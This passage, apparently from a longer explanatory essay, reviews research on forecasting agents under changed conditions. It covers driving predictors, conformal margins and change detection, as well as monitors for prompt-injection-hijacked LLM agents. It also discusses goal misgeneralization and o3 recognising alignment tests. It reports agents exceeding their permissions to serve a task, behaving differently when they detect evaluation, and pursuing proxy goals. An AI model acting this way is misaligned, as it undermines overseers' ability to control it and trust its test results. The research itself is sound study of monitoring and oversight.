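- EgoSafeShift holds out the scenes with the highest scores for danger to the car, such as those where several vehicles cross its intended path.
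- Environments holds out unfamiliar road layouts. The researchers turned each map into a network of connected lanes, sorted the networks into ten groups, and held out the groups that were most distinct from the rest. These were mostly long, straight roads with few crossings.

Each predictor offers six possible paths, and its error is the distance between the true final position and the nearest of the six predicted ones. The naive predictor sees only the car's own past movement, while the other four also see the map and other road users. The table shows how much each predictor's error grew from familiar to held-out scenes:

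| Predictor | Random split | BackgroundAgents | EgoSafeShift | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | +1% | +12% | +3% | −5% |
| AutoBot | −1% | +27% | +21% | +37% |
| SceneTransformer | +1% | +23% | +8% | +17% |
| Wayformer | +1% | +21% | +11% | +8% |
| MTR | 0% | +21% | +11% | +8% |

Part of this growth in error probably has nothing to do with unfamiliarity. The naive predictor receives no data on other road users, so deleting them can't affect it, yet its error rose by 12% in that test. Crowded scenes are apparently harder to forecast anyway, which may account for around half of the other predictors' loss of accuracy there. In Environments, unfamiliarity is the more likely cause, because the other four predictors did worse on the held-out roads even though those roads were slightly easier for the naive predictor.

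The predictor that loses the least accuracy when conditions change isn't necessarily the best one to use. Navarro and colleagues ranked the predictors by accuracy and by how well they kept it, and the two rankings were nearly opposite. The naive predictor was the most stable, mainly because it was inaccurate to begin with. Its error on held-out scenes was between 7.7 and 12.8 metres, while Wayformer's was between 2.4 and 2.9 metres.

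Average distance can also hide the errors that matter most. In EgoSafeShift, the final error grew by 11% on average across the five predictors, but the share of scenes in which a predicted path came within 25 centimetres of another road user's actual path rose by about a quarter, from 4.9% to 6.0%.

The researchers trained each predictor only once per test, so differences of a few percentage points could be chance. They also used a small part of Waymo's data, and predictors trained on all of it might lose less accuracy.

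Better training methods can reduce the loss of accuracy in new conditions, but they don't eliminate it. *LongComp* (2025) tested forecasts on combinations of a car's own situation and the surrounding traffic that were kept out of the training data, and adjusted for how difficult the scenes were. Error rose by 5.0% in a "closed-world" test and by 14.7% in a more demanding "open-world" one. Improved training methods cut these increases to 2.8% and 11.5%, and also slightly improved forecasts for familiar scenes.

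*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) reports a similar result for models that plan a car's own path. Models that write out their reasoning coped better with rare situations than older models did, but most models' average scores were in the range that the researchers associate with ignoring an instruction or driving at the wrong speed.

An observer may be able to estimate such losses before relying on a forecast. In *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026) trained a predictor on each of 24 collections of recorded traffic and tested it on the other 23, which gave 552 pairs. They trained a separate model to summarise each scene in 32 numbers, and measured how far these numbers differed between collections. Forecasting error tended to be larger when the difference was larger,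 with a rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean identical rankings).

This measure depends on the direction of the change. Waymo's recordings include most of what happens in nuScenes, a smaller collection from Boston and Singapore, but nuScenes lacks much of what happens in Waymo's. A predictor trained on Waymo's data should therefore do better on nuScenes than one trained on nuScenes does on Waymo's data, as earlier studies had found.

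However, the method needs a sample of scenes from the new conditions, so an observer can't apply it to conditions that nobody has recorded. Faster traffic also tends to produce larger errors in metres, which may explain some of the correlation. Comparing average speeds alone gave a rank correlation of 0.62.

### Putting a margin around a forecast

If an observer can't prevent larger errors, she can at least try to state how large they might be. Conformal prediction does this by turning past errors into a margin. Suppose she has forecast a robot's arrival time on 99 trips. She sorts her errors from smallest to largest, and if she wants to be right 90% of the time, she uses the 90th smallest as her margin. If that error is six minutes, her next forecast might be "2:30, give or take six minutes". In general, with n past errors and a target miss rate α, the margin is the kth smallest error, where

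k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

This works because the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when it is ranked with the 99 old ones from smallest to largest. It has a 90% chance of being in the first 90 places, where it is no larger than the margin. The argument requires only that the trips are exchangeable, meaning that any order of the 100 errors is equally likely. The forecasts can be very inaccurate, although the margin will then be very wide.

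The 90% is an average over all trips and all the records she might have collected. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) applied the method to vehicles in nuScenes, with a forecast that each vehicle would keep its current speed and direction for six seconds. Over 1,000 repetitions, each with a different sample of 1,000 past errors, the margin contained the true position 90.1% of the time on average, but only 55% of the samples produced a margin that did so at least 90% of the time. The margin was about 24 metres, which is too wide to show which lane a car will be in.

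When conditions change, the new error is no longer equally likely to take each place in the ranking. If roadworks double all the robot's errors, a six-minute margin will cover only the trips on which the error would previously have been three minutes or less. If 60% of the old errors were that small, the forecast will be right 60% of the time instead of the intended 90%.

The nuScenes experiment showed a loss of this size when researchers set the margin using vehicles that drove straight and applied it to vehicles that turned. The margin then contained the true position only 66.9% of the time. Moving from Boston to Singapore had almost no effect, although traffic drives on opposite sides of the road in the two cities. In one city, 90% of forecasts were within 23.9 metres of the true position, and in the other, 90% were within 23.7 metres. The forecast fails when a vehicle turns or changes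 speed, which happens in both cities, so how different the new conditions look is a poor guide to whether a margin will remain reliable.

A change in conditions can also make a margin too wide. In *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026), a 90% margin based on slow traffic contained the true path of faster vehicles 99.8% of the time, because the faster vehicles drove straighter. The researchers concluded that the margin was robust to changes in speed, but they tested only the change from slow to fast. By the same reasoning, a margin based on fast traffic would probably be too narrow for slow traffic.

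There are several ways to repair a margin:

- Replace the old errors. The same researchers trained a predictor on pedestrians in four places and used half the recordings from a fifth to set the margin. On the other half, it contained the true path about 91% of the time. An observer with some results from the new conditions can therefore keep her old predictor and change only the margin.
- Give more weight to old errors from conditions that have become more common. This works only if the same conditions still lead to the same outcomes, and if she knows how much more common they are.
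- Widen the margin by an assumed limit on the size of the shift, as *When Environments Shift* (2026) does. The guarantee then depends on that limit. Among the nuScenes vehicles, the error that 90% of forecasts stayed within was 20.2 metres for those driving straight and 29.7 for those turning. An observer would have had to add about 9.5 metres, but she could hardly have known this without seeing vehicles turn.

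### Adjusting the margin after each miss

An observer who learns the outcome of each forecast can let the misses set the margin. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, propose a simple rule:

new α = old α + γ × (target α − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the outcome fell outside the margin and 0 if it didn't, and γ determines how strongly the rule reacts. Suppose the target and the current α are both 0.10, and γ is 0.05. A miss changes α to 0.10 + 0.05 × (0.10 − 1) = 0.055, which widens the next margin. A success raises α to only 0.105, so it takes nine successes to cancel one miss. With the same 99 past errors, three misses in a row would have this effect:

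| Forecast | α | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 90th smallest error | Miss |
| 2 | 0.055 | 95th smallest error | Miss |
| 3 | 0.010 | Largest error | Miss |
| 4 | −0.035 | Infinite | Success |

A forecast with an infinite margin can't miss, so α then rises by 0.005 each time. The margin stays infinite for nine forecasts, then returns to the largest past error.

The rule guarantees that the long-run share of misses approaches the target, whatever happens to the conditions. After T forecasts, the difference between the two is at most

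(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γ × T)

where α₁ is the starting value. In this example the bound is 19/T, so the share of misses could still be 19 percentage points from the target after 100 forecasts, but no more than 1.9 points after 1,000. A smaller γ makes the margin steadier but slower to adapt. With the value of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, the bound after 1,000 forecasts is about 18 points.

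In one experiment, researchers forecast the votes in about 3,000 American counties in the 2020 presidential election, moving from east to west. A method that kept α fixed missed much more often whenever the forecasts reached a new time zone. With a rule that adjusted α, the share of results that fell within the predicted ranges stayed close to 90% throughout.

But a long-run average doesn't guarantee that the next forecast will be correct or useful. An observer could meet a 90% target by making nine forecasts too vague to be wrong for every one that is certain to be wrong. The adaptive rule is much more sensible than that, but its guarantee alone doesn't rule out such forecasts. The guarantee also allows misses to cluster, perhaps all on the first icy morning. Since the rule adjusts only after a miss, it can't help if the first miss results in a collision.

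The follow-up paper, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), adds that much of the original theory assumes a fixed set of past errors for comparison. This is a poor assumption when conditions shift, because the observer should then use her most recent errors.

Infinite margins are also a practical problem. *CoCoNav* (2026) tested an adaptive margin on forecasts for a robot moving through a crowd, and the margin repeatedly grew to infinity when conditions shifted. An infinite margin means a pedestrian could be anywhere, so the robot has no safe place to go. With either of two alternative methods that kept the margin finite, the robot reached its destination on every run of a test with eight pedestrians.

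### Noticing that a baseline has expired

A rise in the observer's own errors is the simplest sign that her baseline no longer applies. If she uses a fixed margin meant to cover 90% of outcomes, she should expect about two misses in 20 forecasts. Six or more would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, so she could treat six or more misses as an alarm. If the true miss rate had risen to 33%, as it did for the turning vehicles, a batch of 20 forecasts would trigger the alarm 69% of the time. Lowering the threshold to five misses would raise this to 84%, but it would also raise the chance of a false alarm to 4% per batch.

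An observer can check for a change after each forecast instead of waiting for a full batch. A method from the 1950s keeps a running total that rises after each miss, falls after each success and never goes below zero. To detect a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 33%, she would add ln(0.33/0.10) ≈ 1.19 for a miss and subtract ln(0.90/0.67) ≈ 0.30 for a success. If the alarm threshold is 4, four misses in a row are enough to trigger it, but with evenly spaced misses, one in every ten forecasts, the total returns to zero before the next miss. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change.

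If the observer uses the adaptive rule, counting misses can mislead her because the rule widens the margin until misses become rare again, so she should also watch the margin. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* similarly suggests that developers apply change detection to the quantities such rules already produce.

Ideally, an observer would notice an unfamiliar situation before making an error in it. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) has a predictor forecast part of a path that the vehicle has already travelled, then calculates how the error would change the predictor's internal settings if it were still in training. Unfamiliar scenes tend to produce different changes from familiar ones. On one collection of driving data, this method raised the AUC for detecting unfamiliar scenes from 0.56 to 0.71. An AUC of 0.71 means that, given one familiar and one unfamiliar scene,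 the method would still pick the wrong one as unfamiliar 29% of the time.

### Why most alarms are false when trouble is rare

Even an excellent detector gives mostly false alarms if the thing it detects is rare enough. Suppose 1 session in 10,000 with a software agent is abnormal. A detector catches 99% of abnormal sessions and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones. In a million sessions, we should expect:

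| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 abnormal sessions | 99 | 1 |
| 999,900 normal sessions | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are correct, or about 1%. The detector would have to flag no more than about 1 in 10,000 normal sessions for half of its alarms to be correct. A better detection rate would hardly help, since catching all 100 abnormal sessions would add one correct alarm.

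These alarms are still useful to someone who can check them quickly, because they reduce a million sessions to about 10,000 and keep nearly all the abnormal ones. If a second detector were equally good and made independent mistakes, about half the sessions that both detectors flagged would be abnormal. But the same unusual but harmless sessions often trigger both detectors, so the improvement would be smaller. People who see 99 false alarms for every real one may also stop checking.

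AUC doesn't reveal this problem, because it compares one abnormal case with one normal case however rare the abnormal ones are. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, show how much this matters for agents built on language models, which an attacker can hijack by hiding instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. They tested detectors that look for signs of hijacking in the record of the agent's tool calls, such as sending a message or opening a file. In eleven earlier evaluations of such detectors, between 16% and 86% of the test cases were attacks or other anomalies, far more than a company would normally see.

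One detector had a seemingly good AUC of 0.879, but if 2% of sessions were attacks, only 7.6% of its alarms would be right. If 0.1% of sessions were attacks, only 0.4% of alarms would be right. The share of correct alarms also depended on which harmless sessions the detector saw. At the 2% rate, 11.7% of alarms would be right if all the harmless sessions were ordinary, but only 3.9% if they were all deliberately difficult cases.

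### Monitoring software agents as their work changes

A detector's own baseline can also become outdated. Abbasi and colleagues hid tool names to imitate an agent that had received new tools. One detector used the exact sequence of tools, and its AUC fell from 0.936 with no names hidden to 0.674 with all of them hidden. This took it from the most accurate detector they compared to the least accurate. The share of normal sessions it wrongly flagged also rose from 4.5% to 74%. A simpler detector that did not use tool names kept an AUC of 0.830 throughout.

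The detector lost accuracy with unfamiliar tools because it represented them all by a single "unknown" marker that had never appeared in its training. When the researchers randomly replaced some tool names with this marker during training, the AUC with no familiar tools rose to 0.794, and the false alarm rate stayed between 5% and 7%.

Detectors of hijacked agents did much worse on a different collection of agent records from the one they were trained on. No detector trained on one collection, AgentDrift, did better than chance on another, AgentDojo, with AUCs between 0.47 and 0.52. One of these detectors reached an AUC of 0.996 when trained and tested on AgentDojo alone. The detectors had probably learned how each collection was made rather than how a hijacked agent behaves. In AgentDrift, for example, the text "2026" appeared in 74% of the harmless training records but only 5% of the attacks.

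A monitor called AlignmentCheck, which wasn't trained on either collection, did far better, with an AUC of 0.93 on AgentDojo. It uses a language model to compare each action with the user's request and judge whether the action serves a goal that the user didn't set. This suggests that judgements based on goals can stay accurate under a change that makes a learned baseline fail. The evidence is limited, because the monitor's developers had evaluated it on AgentDojo and may have refined it there.

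AlignmentCheck didn't solve the problem of false alarms either. If 2% of AgentDojo sessions were attacks, about 10% of its alarms would be correct with an open Llama model and about 32% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. On AgentDrift, the figure for Claude was only 5%.

Some monitors do not use a language model as a judge. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) describes one that represents a programming agent's actions as a graph and applies fixed rules to detect drift in its behaviour. It checks each action after the agent chooses it but before the agent carries it out, which leaves time to intervene. Fixed rules always produce the same result for the same record, which a language model may not do, but they can find only patterns that someone has thought to describe.

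Agents can also exceed their permissions without any attacker. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) examined 600 runs in which agents based on three language models did this during multi-step tasks. Three language models judged the first violation in each run. They found that 85.4% of these violations helped with the task and showed no sign of an error by the agent, while another 12.0% helped with the task but also showed signs of an error. The judges barely agreed on why the agents had failed, so the study is weak evidence about the cause.

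If most violations serve the user's task, a monitor that checks only for goals other than the user's will probably miss them. An agent that opens a colleague's private folder to finish the user's report is still pursuing the user's goal, so an observer would also have to compare its actions with its permissions.

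## What past behaviour can prove about new conditions

Most ways of coping with a shift need some results from the new conditions, or at least a guess at how different they are. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out which options an observer with only the old records can be certain an idealised agent will reject after the change. The observer has seen the results of every option in the old conditions. She knows what the agent is trying to maximise, and she assumes that it always picks the option it expects to do best. She doesn't know what it believes about causes and effects, except that its beliefs fit the records.

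### Two sets of beliefs that fit the same records

A causal model consists of rules for how each thing in a situation depends on the others and on hidden factors, together with the probabilities of those factors. Bellot and colleagues use one to represent the agent's world model. They claim only that the agent behaves as if it contained such a model, not that it literally does.

An intervention sets one thing to a fixed value, regardless of what normally determines it, and leaves the rules for everything else unchanged. For example, a doctor could intervene by giving every patient a drug that holds their blood pressure at a certain level. Selecting patients who already have that blood pressure is not an intervention, because they may differ from other patients in ways that also affect their recovery.

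An agent is grounded in the old conditions if its beliefs about the results of each choice match what happens there. An agent that has learned by trial and error might come close to this. Grounding concerns only what happens, so a grounded agent can still be wrong about why it happens.

The paper's main example is an AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, and tries to make as many patients as possible recover. Blood pressure is either 0 or 1, and the treatment doesn't affect it. There are five equally common types of patient, although nobody can see which type a patient is:

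| Patient type | Blood pressure | With treatment 0 | With treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Doesn't recover | Recovers |
| 2 | 0 | Doesn't recover | Recovers |
| 3 | 0 | Recovers | Doesn't recover |
| 4 | 1 | Recovers | Recovers |
| 5 | 0 | Doesn't recover | Doesn't recover |

Treatment 0 cures 40% of patients and treatment 1 cures 60%, so an observer can predict that a grounded AI will choose treatment 1.

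Now suppose that all patients start taking a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at 1. Nothing changes for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was 1 already. But the records contain no results for types 2, 3 and 5 at this blood pressure, so the AI could believe almost anything about them. Here are two possible world models, with the patients that each one expects to recover:

| Patient type | Model A, treatment 0 | Model A, treatment 1 | Model B, treatment 0 | Model B, treatment 1 |
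|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Share expected to recover | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

An AI with model A will choose treatment 1, and an AI with model B will choose treatment 0. Both models match the original table exactly, so the observer couldn't tell which one the AI has by watching it treat another million patients in the old conditions.

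Among patients in the records who already had a blood pressure of 1, treatment 1 cured everyone, while treatment 0 cured only half. Treatment 1 therefore seems better, but an observer who extrapolated from those patients would be wrong about an AI that explains the same data with model B.

This problem arises only if the AI knows about the second drug. If nobody told it, it would keep using its old beliefs, and the observer could safely predict treatment 1. An agent that doesn't know its conditions have changed can be easier to predict than one that does, though its choices may be worse.

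### When the observer can rule out a choice

The preference gap is the difference between the results the agent expects from two options. In the medical example, it can range from −1 to 1, and the AI chooses treatment 1 if the gap in favour of treatment 1 is positive.

Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if there is at least one option that it would reject under every world model that fits the records. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all options but one. Both senses are much narrower than the usual meaning of "predictable". Weak predictability can be enough for safety if the observer can rule out the dangerous option.

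To find out whether she can rule out a treatment, the observer calculates the lowest preference gap that fits the records. With blood pressure fixed at 1, types 1 and 4 certainly recover under treatment 1. They make up 40% of patients, so the AI must value treatment 1 at 0.4 or more. Since it could believe that everyone else recovers too, it might value treatment 1 at 1.0. Under treatment 0, type 4 certainly recovers and type 1 certainly doesn't, so the value is between 0.2 and 0.8. The lowest possible gaps are therefore

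in favour of treatment 1: 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4

in favour of treatment 0: 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8

The observer could rule out one treatment only if the lowest gap in favour of the other were above zero. The lowest gap is negative for both treatments, so she can't rule out either. The records still narrow the possibilities a little, because without them both lowest gaps would be −1.

The paper's first theorem turns this calculation into a general test. Suppose a share q of the old cases already met the new condition, and the agent's choice doesn't affect whether a case meets it. Among those cases, option d succeeded at a rate r and option d* at a rate r*. The agent must value d at q × r or more, and it can value d* at up to q × r* + (1 − q). The observer can therefore rule out d* if

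r − r* > (1 − q) / q

| Share of old cases that already met the new condition | Difference in success rates needed to rule out the worse option |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | Impossible |
| 60% | More than 67 points |
| 75% | More than 33 points |
| 90% | More than 11 points |
| 99% | More than 1 point |

In the medical example, only 40% of patients had a blood pressure of 1, so no results could have been lopsided enough to pass the test. Bellot and colleagues also prove that if no pair of options passes, then for any option there is a world model that fits the records and makes that option at least as good as the others. A cleverer analysis of the same records wouldn't help unless the observer added assumptions.

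It is harder to predict how the AI will treat a particular group, such as patients who report headaches. The required difference is then (1 − q)/p, where q is the share of old cases that met the new condition and p is the share that met it and also involved a headache. If 90% of patients met the condition and half of those had headaches, the observer needs a difference of more than 22 percentage points. If only one in ten of those had headaches, she can't rule out anything, because the required difference exceeds 100 points. The AI might also believe that the second drug causes headaches, in which case the patients who report them under the new condition are different from those who reported them before.

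### Several environments, unknown changes and partial data

The second theorem concerns agents that the observer has seen in several environments. Suppose a new clinic will fix every patient's blood pressure at 1 and put them all on a low-salt diet. Only 30% of patients in the old clinic met both conditions, so the observer can't rule anything out from that clinic alone. But another clinic, similar in other respects, already puts everyone on the diet, and 90% of its patients have a blood pressure of 1. If the AI is grounded in both clinics, a difference of more than 11 points in the clinic with the diet is enough for the observer to rule something out.

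The observer can also combine the clinics, using one to find the lowest value the AI could give treatment 1 and the other to find the highest value it could give treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues prove that an environment that already contains part of the change never gives a worse bound than the original environment. The observer can therefore learn more from a few well-chosen environments than from a very long record from one place.

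Sometimes people know that something will change but not how. For example, a hospital might tell the AI only that its new patients' blood pressure has different causes. The third theorem shows that the observer then cannot rule anything out, whatever the old records contain.

Suppose the AI believes that every new patient will have the opposite blood pressure to the one they would have had before. The old records contain no results for any type of patient at the opposite blood pressure, so the AI could believe that treatment 1 will always fail and treatment 0 will always work, or the reverse. The preference gap could therefore be anything from −1 to 1. When the second drug fixed blood pressure at 1, the observer could still rely on the old records for types 1 and 4, because nothing changed for them, but she can't rely on the records for any type when the change is unspecified.

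The fourth theorem shows how some data from the new setting can help. Suppose the new patients are older, and a survey finds that 90% of them have a blood pressure of 1. The AI knows this figure, but nobody has tried either treatment on these patients. If we take 100 of them, 20 of each type, how might the AI value the treatments for the 90 whose blood pressure is 1?

Under treatment 1, only types 2, 3 and 5 could fail to recover at this blood pressure. They number at most 60, so at least 30 of the 90 people recover. Under treatment 0, the 20 people of type 1 don't recover. Ten of them might have a blood pressure of 0 and so not be among the 90, which means at most 80 of the 90 recover. Treatment 1's recovery rate minus treatment 0's could therefore be as low as 30/90 − 80/90, or about −0.56. This bound is tighter than the −1 for an unspecified change, but looser than the −0.4 for a known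 intervention.

In the other direction, the paper's formula gives −1, although counting the same way gives −0.89. Bellot and colleagues acknowledge that the formula doesn't always give the best possible bound, so an agent may be predictable even when the formula doesn't show it. The theorem also assumes that the new patients differ from the old ones only in what determines their blood pressure, so the calculation doesn't apply if they also have weaker livers.

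An observer can't establish some of an agent's beliefs from its behaviour, even in the old conditions. By one definition, a decision is fair to a man if he would have done equally well had he been a woman. If 70% of men recover with a treatment, the agent might believe that anywhere from 0% to 100% of those same men would have recovered as women. Bellot and colleagues prove that every value in this range fits the records. An observer therefore can't tell just by watching an agent whether it considers its decisions fair in this sense.

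### Rough beliefs and proxy goals

No real agent's beliefs match the world exactly. If the observer allows for errors, more world models fit the records and the bounds become looser. Bellot and colleagues supposed that the medical AI's probabilities for what happens under each treatment could be wrong by up to 10 percentage points. They sampled possible beliefs within that limit and estimated the lowest gaps at −0.55 and −0.88, compared with −0.4 and −0.8 for exact beliefs. A random sample can miss the worst case, and a direct calculation gives −0.6 and −0.9 if the limit applies to each treatment separately.

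The agent may also be pursuing a proxy, a goal that resembles the intended one. The medical AI might aim to improve its own measure of a patient's progress, while the observer sees only whether the patient recovers. If she knows nothing about how that measure relates to recovery, the gap can again be anything from −1 to 1.

Suppose she knows that, among patients with a blood pressure of 1, the AI counts at least 90% of recoveries as successes. With blood pressure fixed at 1, it must value treatment 1 at 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 or more. But it may also count some patients who don't recover as successes, so it could value treatment 0 at up to 1. The value of treatment 1 minus that of treatment 0 is therefore at least 0.36 − 1 = −0.64. By the same reasoning, the value of treatment 0 minus that of treatment 1 is at least 0.18 − 1 = −0.82.

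This kind of knowledge is never enough to rule out a treatment, because the AI might still value that treatment at 1. The observer also needs a limit on how often the AI counts a failure as a success. Suppose 95% of patients already have a blood pressure of 1, and 90% of those patients recover with treatment 1 and 30% with treatment 0. If the AI counts at least 90% of recoveries and at most 10% of failures as successes, it must value treatment 1 at 0.77 or more and treatment 0 at no more than 0.40. The observer can then rule out treatment 0 without knowing exactly what the AI is trying to achieve.

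### Agents that kept their skills but pursued another goal

A proxy can match the intended goal in every old situation but lead to completely different behaviour in a new one. This is called goal misgeneralization when the agent remains skilful in the new conditions but pursues the wrong goal.

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and rewarded them only for reaching it. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles, but they often missed the coin and went to the end of the level. They seemed to have learned to move right instead of to find the coin. The researchers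 counted this separately from failures of skill, in which the agent died or got stuck before reaching the coin or the end of the level.

An observer who assumed that these agents wanted the coin would have confidently predicted the wrong behaviour. An observer using the first theorem would have avoided this mistake, but only because she couldn't have ruled out any behaviour. The coin had been at the right-hand end in every training level, so none of the old cases met the new condition.

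Counting coins would have been a poor way to notice the problem. In the follow-up *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin always on the right still collected it in 59% of test levels. But a baseline agent collected it in 55.5%, and the researchers thought better avoidance of monsters and lava could explain the difference. A level in which the agent had to turn back for the coin was more revealing. The ordinary agent stayed stuck, while an agent that had kept learning on the new levels, without any rewards there, went back and got the coin.

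More varied training makes this failure less likely. In the original experiments, agents became more likely to pursue the coin when it was randomly placed in more of their training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could then find it anywhere. This benefit comes from changing the agent's goal, so it differs from the one in the second theorem, where more varied records only help the observer work out what an existing agent believes.

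*Institutional AI* (2026) describes similar cases. In one game, agents used keys to open chests and trained with twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed this ratio, the agents still collected every key, although only half were useful. A language model called Gopher learned to ask for missing values before it evaluated an expression, but it also asked questions when no values were missing.

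Whether an observer notices a proxy goal before conditions change depends on how often, until then, it leads to different behaviour from the intended goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines a "proxy-distinguishing" shift as one in which few training levels separate the two goals but most later levels do. If 1 training level in 1,000 separates them, then by the 3/n rule an observer would have to watch about 3,000 levels to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one that does.

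In the extreme case, two goals lead to the same best behaviour in all training conditions. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call such conditions ambiguous in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They prove that if a training method could produce any agent that performs well in these conditions, it may produce one that later pursues the wrong goal.

They also point out that the earlier bounds cover only proxies that remain correlated with the intended goal after the shift. The medical example seems to need slightly less, since it assumes a close match only among old patients who already had a blood pressure of 1. But someone watching CoinRun agents couldn't have checked even this, because no old levels had the coin anywhere else.

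Asking the agent what it will do doesn't solve this problem, because training an agent to be honest runs into the same ambiguity. Suppose developers train an agent to say whether pieces of code are correct, using examples that a human engineer has labelled without mistakes. An agent that reports what it believes about the code and one that predicts the engineer's label will give the same answers on these examples. They differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find, and such code can't be part of the training. Friedl and colleagues prove that feedback on an agent's behaviour can't guarantee honesty, even if all the feedback during training is correct.

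### Proof and probability

These results are about what an observer can prove, but she may be able to make a good forecast without a proof. In the medical example, the records don't show the result of either treatment in patients of types 2, 3 and 5 at a blood pressure of 1, so six results are unknown. Suppose the observer thinks the AI is equally likely to expect a recovery or a failure in each case. That gives 64 equally likely sets of beliefs. The AI prefers treatment 1 in 42 of them, is indifferent in 15, and prefers treatment 0 in seven. Model B is the most extreme of those seven.

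So the observer has some reason to expect treatment 1, even though she can't rule out treatment 0. But this forecast depends on treating the six unknown results as coin tosses, and nothing in the records supports that. If she learned that the AI had read about a dangerous interaction between treatment 1 and the second drug, she should expect treatment 0 instead. Bellot and colleagues say that their bounds cover every behaviour compatible with the data, and they describe the lack of probabilities as a possible limitation. Similarly, the impossibility result of Friedl and colleagues shows that training may produce the wrong goal, but not how often it will.

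Knowledge about causes can help even more. Suppose the observer knows that, according to the AI's world model, no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery. She can then use data on patients who naturally have a blood pressure of 1 to work out what the AI expects for patients whose blood pressure a drug has fixed at 1. The AI must value treatment 1 at 1.0 and treatment 0 at 0.5, so she can be certain it will choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues show that the bounds also tighten under a weaker assumption, which rules out such hidden factors only among patients who share some other observed characteristic.

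But the agent has to have this knowledge too. If a doctor knows how blood pressure affects recovery but the AI is mistaken about it, attributing her own beliefs to the AI will lead her to predict its behaviour badly. She can't tell from the old records whether the AI shares her beliefs, since models A and B fit those records equally well. When a company claims that its agent's record rules out some dangerous action in conditions the agent has rarely met, it must also be assuming something about the agent's world model. Customers should ask what that assumption is and why they should believe it.

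Another objection is that real agents don't always choose the option they expect to be best. Agents walk into walls they have correctly reported, although capable language models make many single decisions that fit a consistent belief. In a poster about the paper, Bellot and colleagues reply that the observer can instead assume "bounded" rationality, which means the agent reliably rejects an option only if another is better by more than some margin λ. The required difference in success rates then becomes (1 − q + λ)/q. If 90% of old cases met the new condition and λ is 0.05, the required difference rises from 11 points to 17.

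This reply works for an agent that overlooks small differences, but not for one that sometimes acts at random, because such an agent may choose an option that it considers much worse. The assumptions are also in some tension, since the observer needs to have seen the results of every option in the old conditions, including those the agent considered inferior, yet she assumes that it will never choose an inferior option in the new ones. Bellot and colleagues suggest that the agent might explore before it settles on a course of action, which is plausible for an agent in training but less so for a finished product.

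An agent may also follow rules unrelated to maximising results. If a developer trains a medical AI never to prescribe a certain drug, an observer who knows this can rule out that drug without any theorem, but one who doesn't might wrongly rule out the alternative because it cures fewer patients.

The theorems also assume that causes don't form loops, so they may be unreliable for a robot in a crowd, where the robot and the pedestrians keep reacting to each other. They further assume that the observer knows the old success rates exactly, but with 100 patients per treatment, a measured difference of 20 percentage points could be off by 14 points in either direction. The true difference might then be only 6 points, too small to rule out a treatment even if 90% of the patients already met the new condition.

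The assumption that an agent has a world model at all is easier to defend. In *General agents need world models*, Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) prove that any agent able to generalise to a wide enough range of multi-step tasks must have learned a predictive model of its environment. They also show how to extract this model from the agent's policy, the complete rule for what it does in each situation and for each goal. This is compatible with the claim that behaviour doesn't reveal an agent's world model, because the observer in the medical example sees only the small part of the policy that covers the AI's usual patients and goal. If she could give it new goals and situations before the real change, she might learn enough about its beliefs to tell model A from model B.

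## Agents that respond to being watched or predicted

Trying an agent in new situations before a real change helps only if the agent behaves there as it would in the real thing. A language model that recognises a test may not. This is one of three ways in which watching or predicting an agent can spoil a forecast:

- The agent detects an observer and behaves differently, as when a delivery robot drives more carefully near an inspector's van.
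- People change their own behaviour because they can predict the agent, as when a teenager steps in front of the robot for fun, knowing it will stop.
- A published forecast changes what it forecasts. If customers read that the robot will be late this evening and order earlier, it may arrive on time.

### How often language models recognise tests

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported on an experimental training run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run rewarded the model for solving hard tasks and came before any safety training. The researchers also gave the model alignment tests, which check whether it behaves as its developers intend, for example by tempting it to falsify a log. Over the run, the share of these tests in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

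Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, add that the model never wrote this in tests of its capabilities. They also found that recognition depends on incentives. In one test, the model learned that a score above a threshold would block its release, and it reasoned about being evaluated more often as training went on. This increase did not occur when they told the model that a score below the threshold would block its release. A rate measured in one test may therefore not apply to another.

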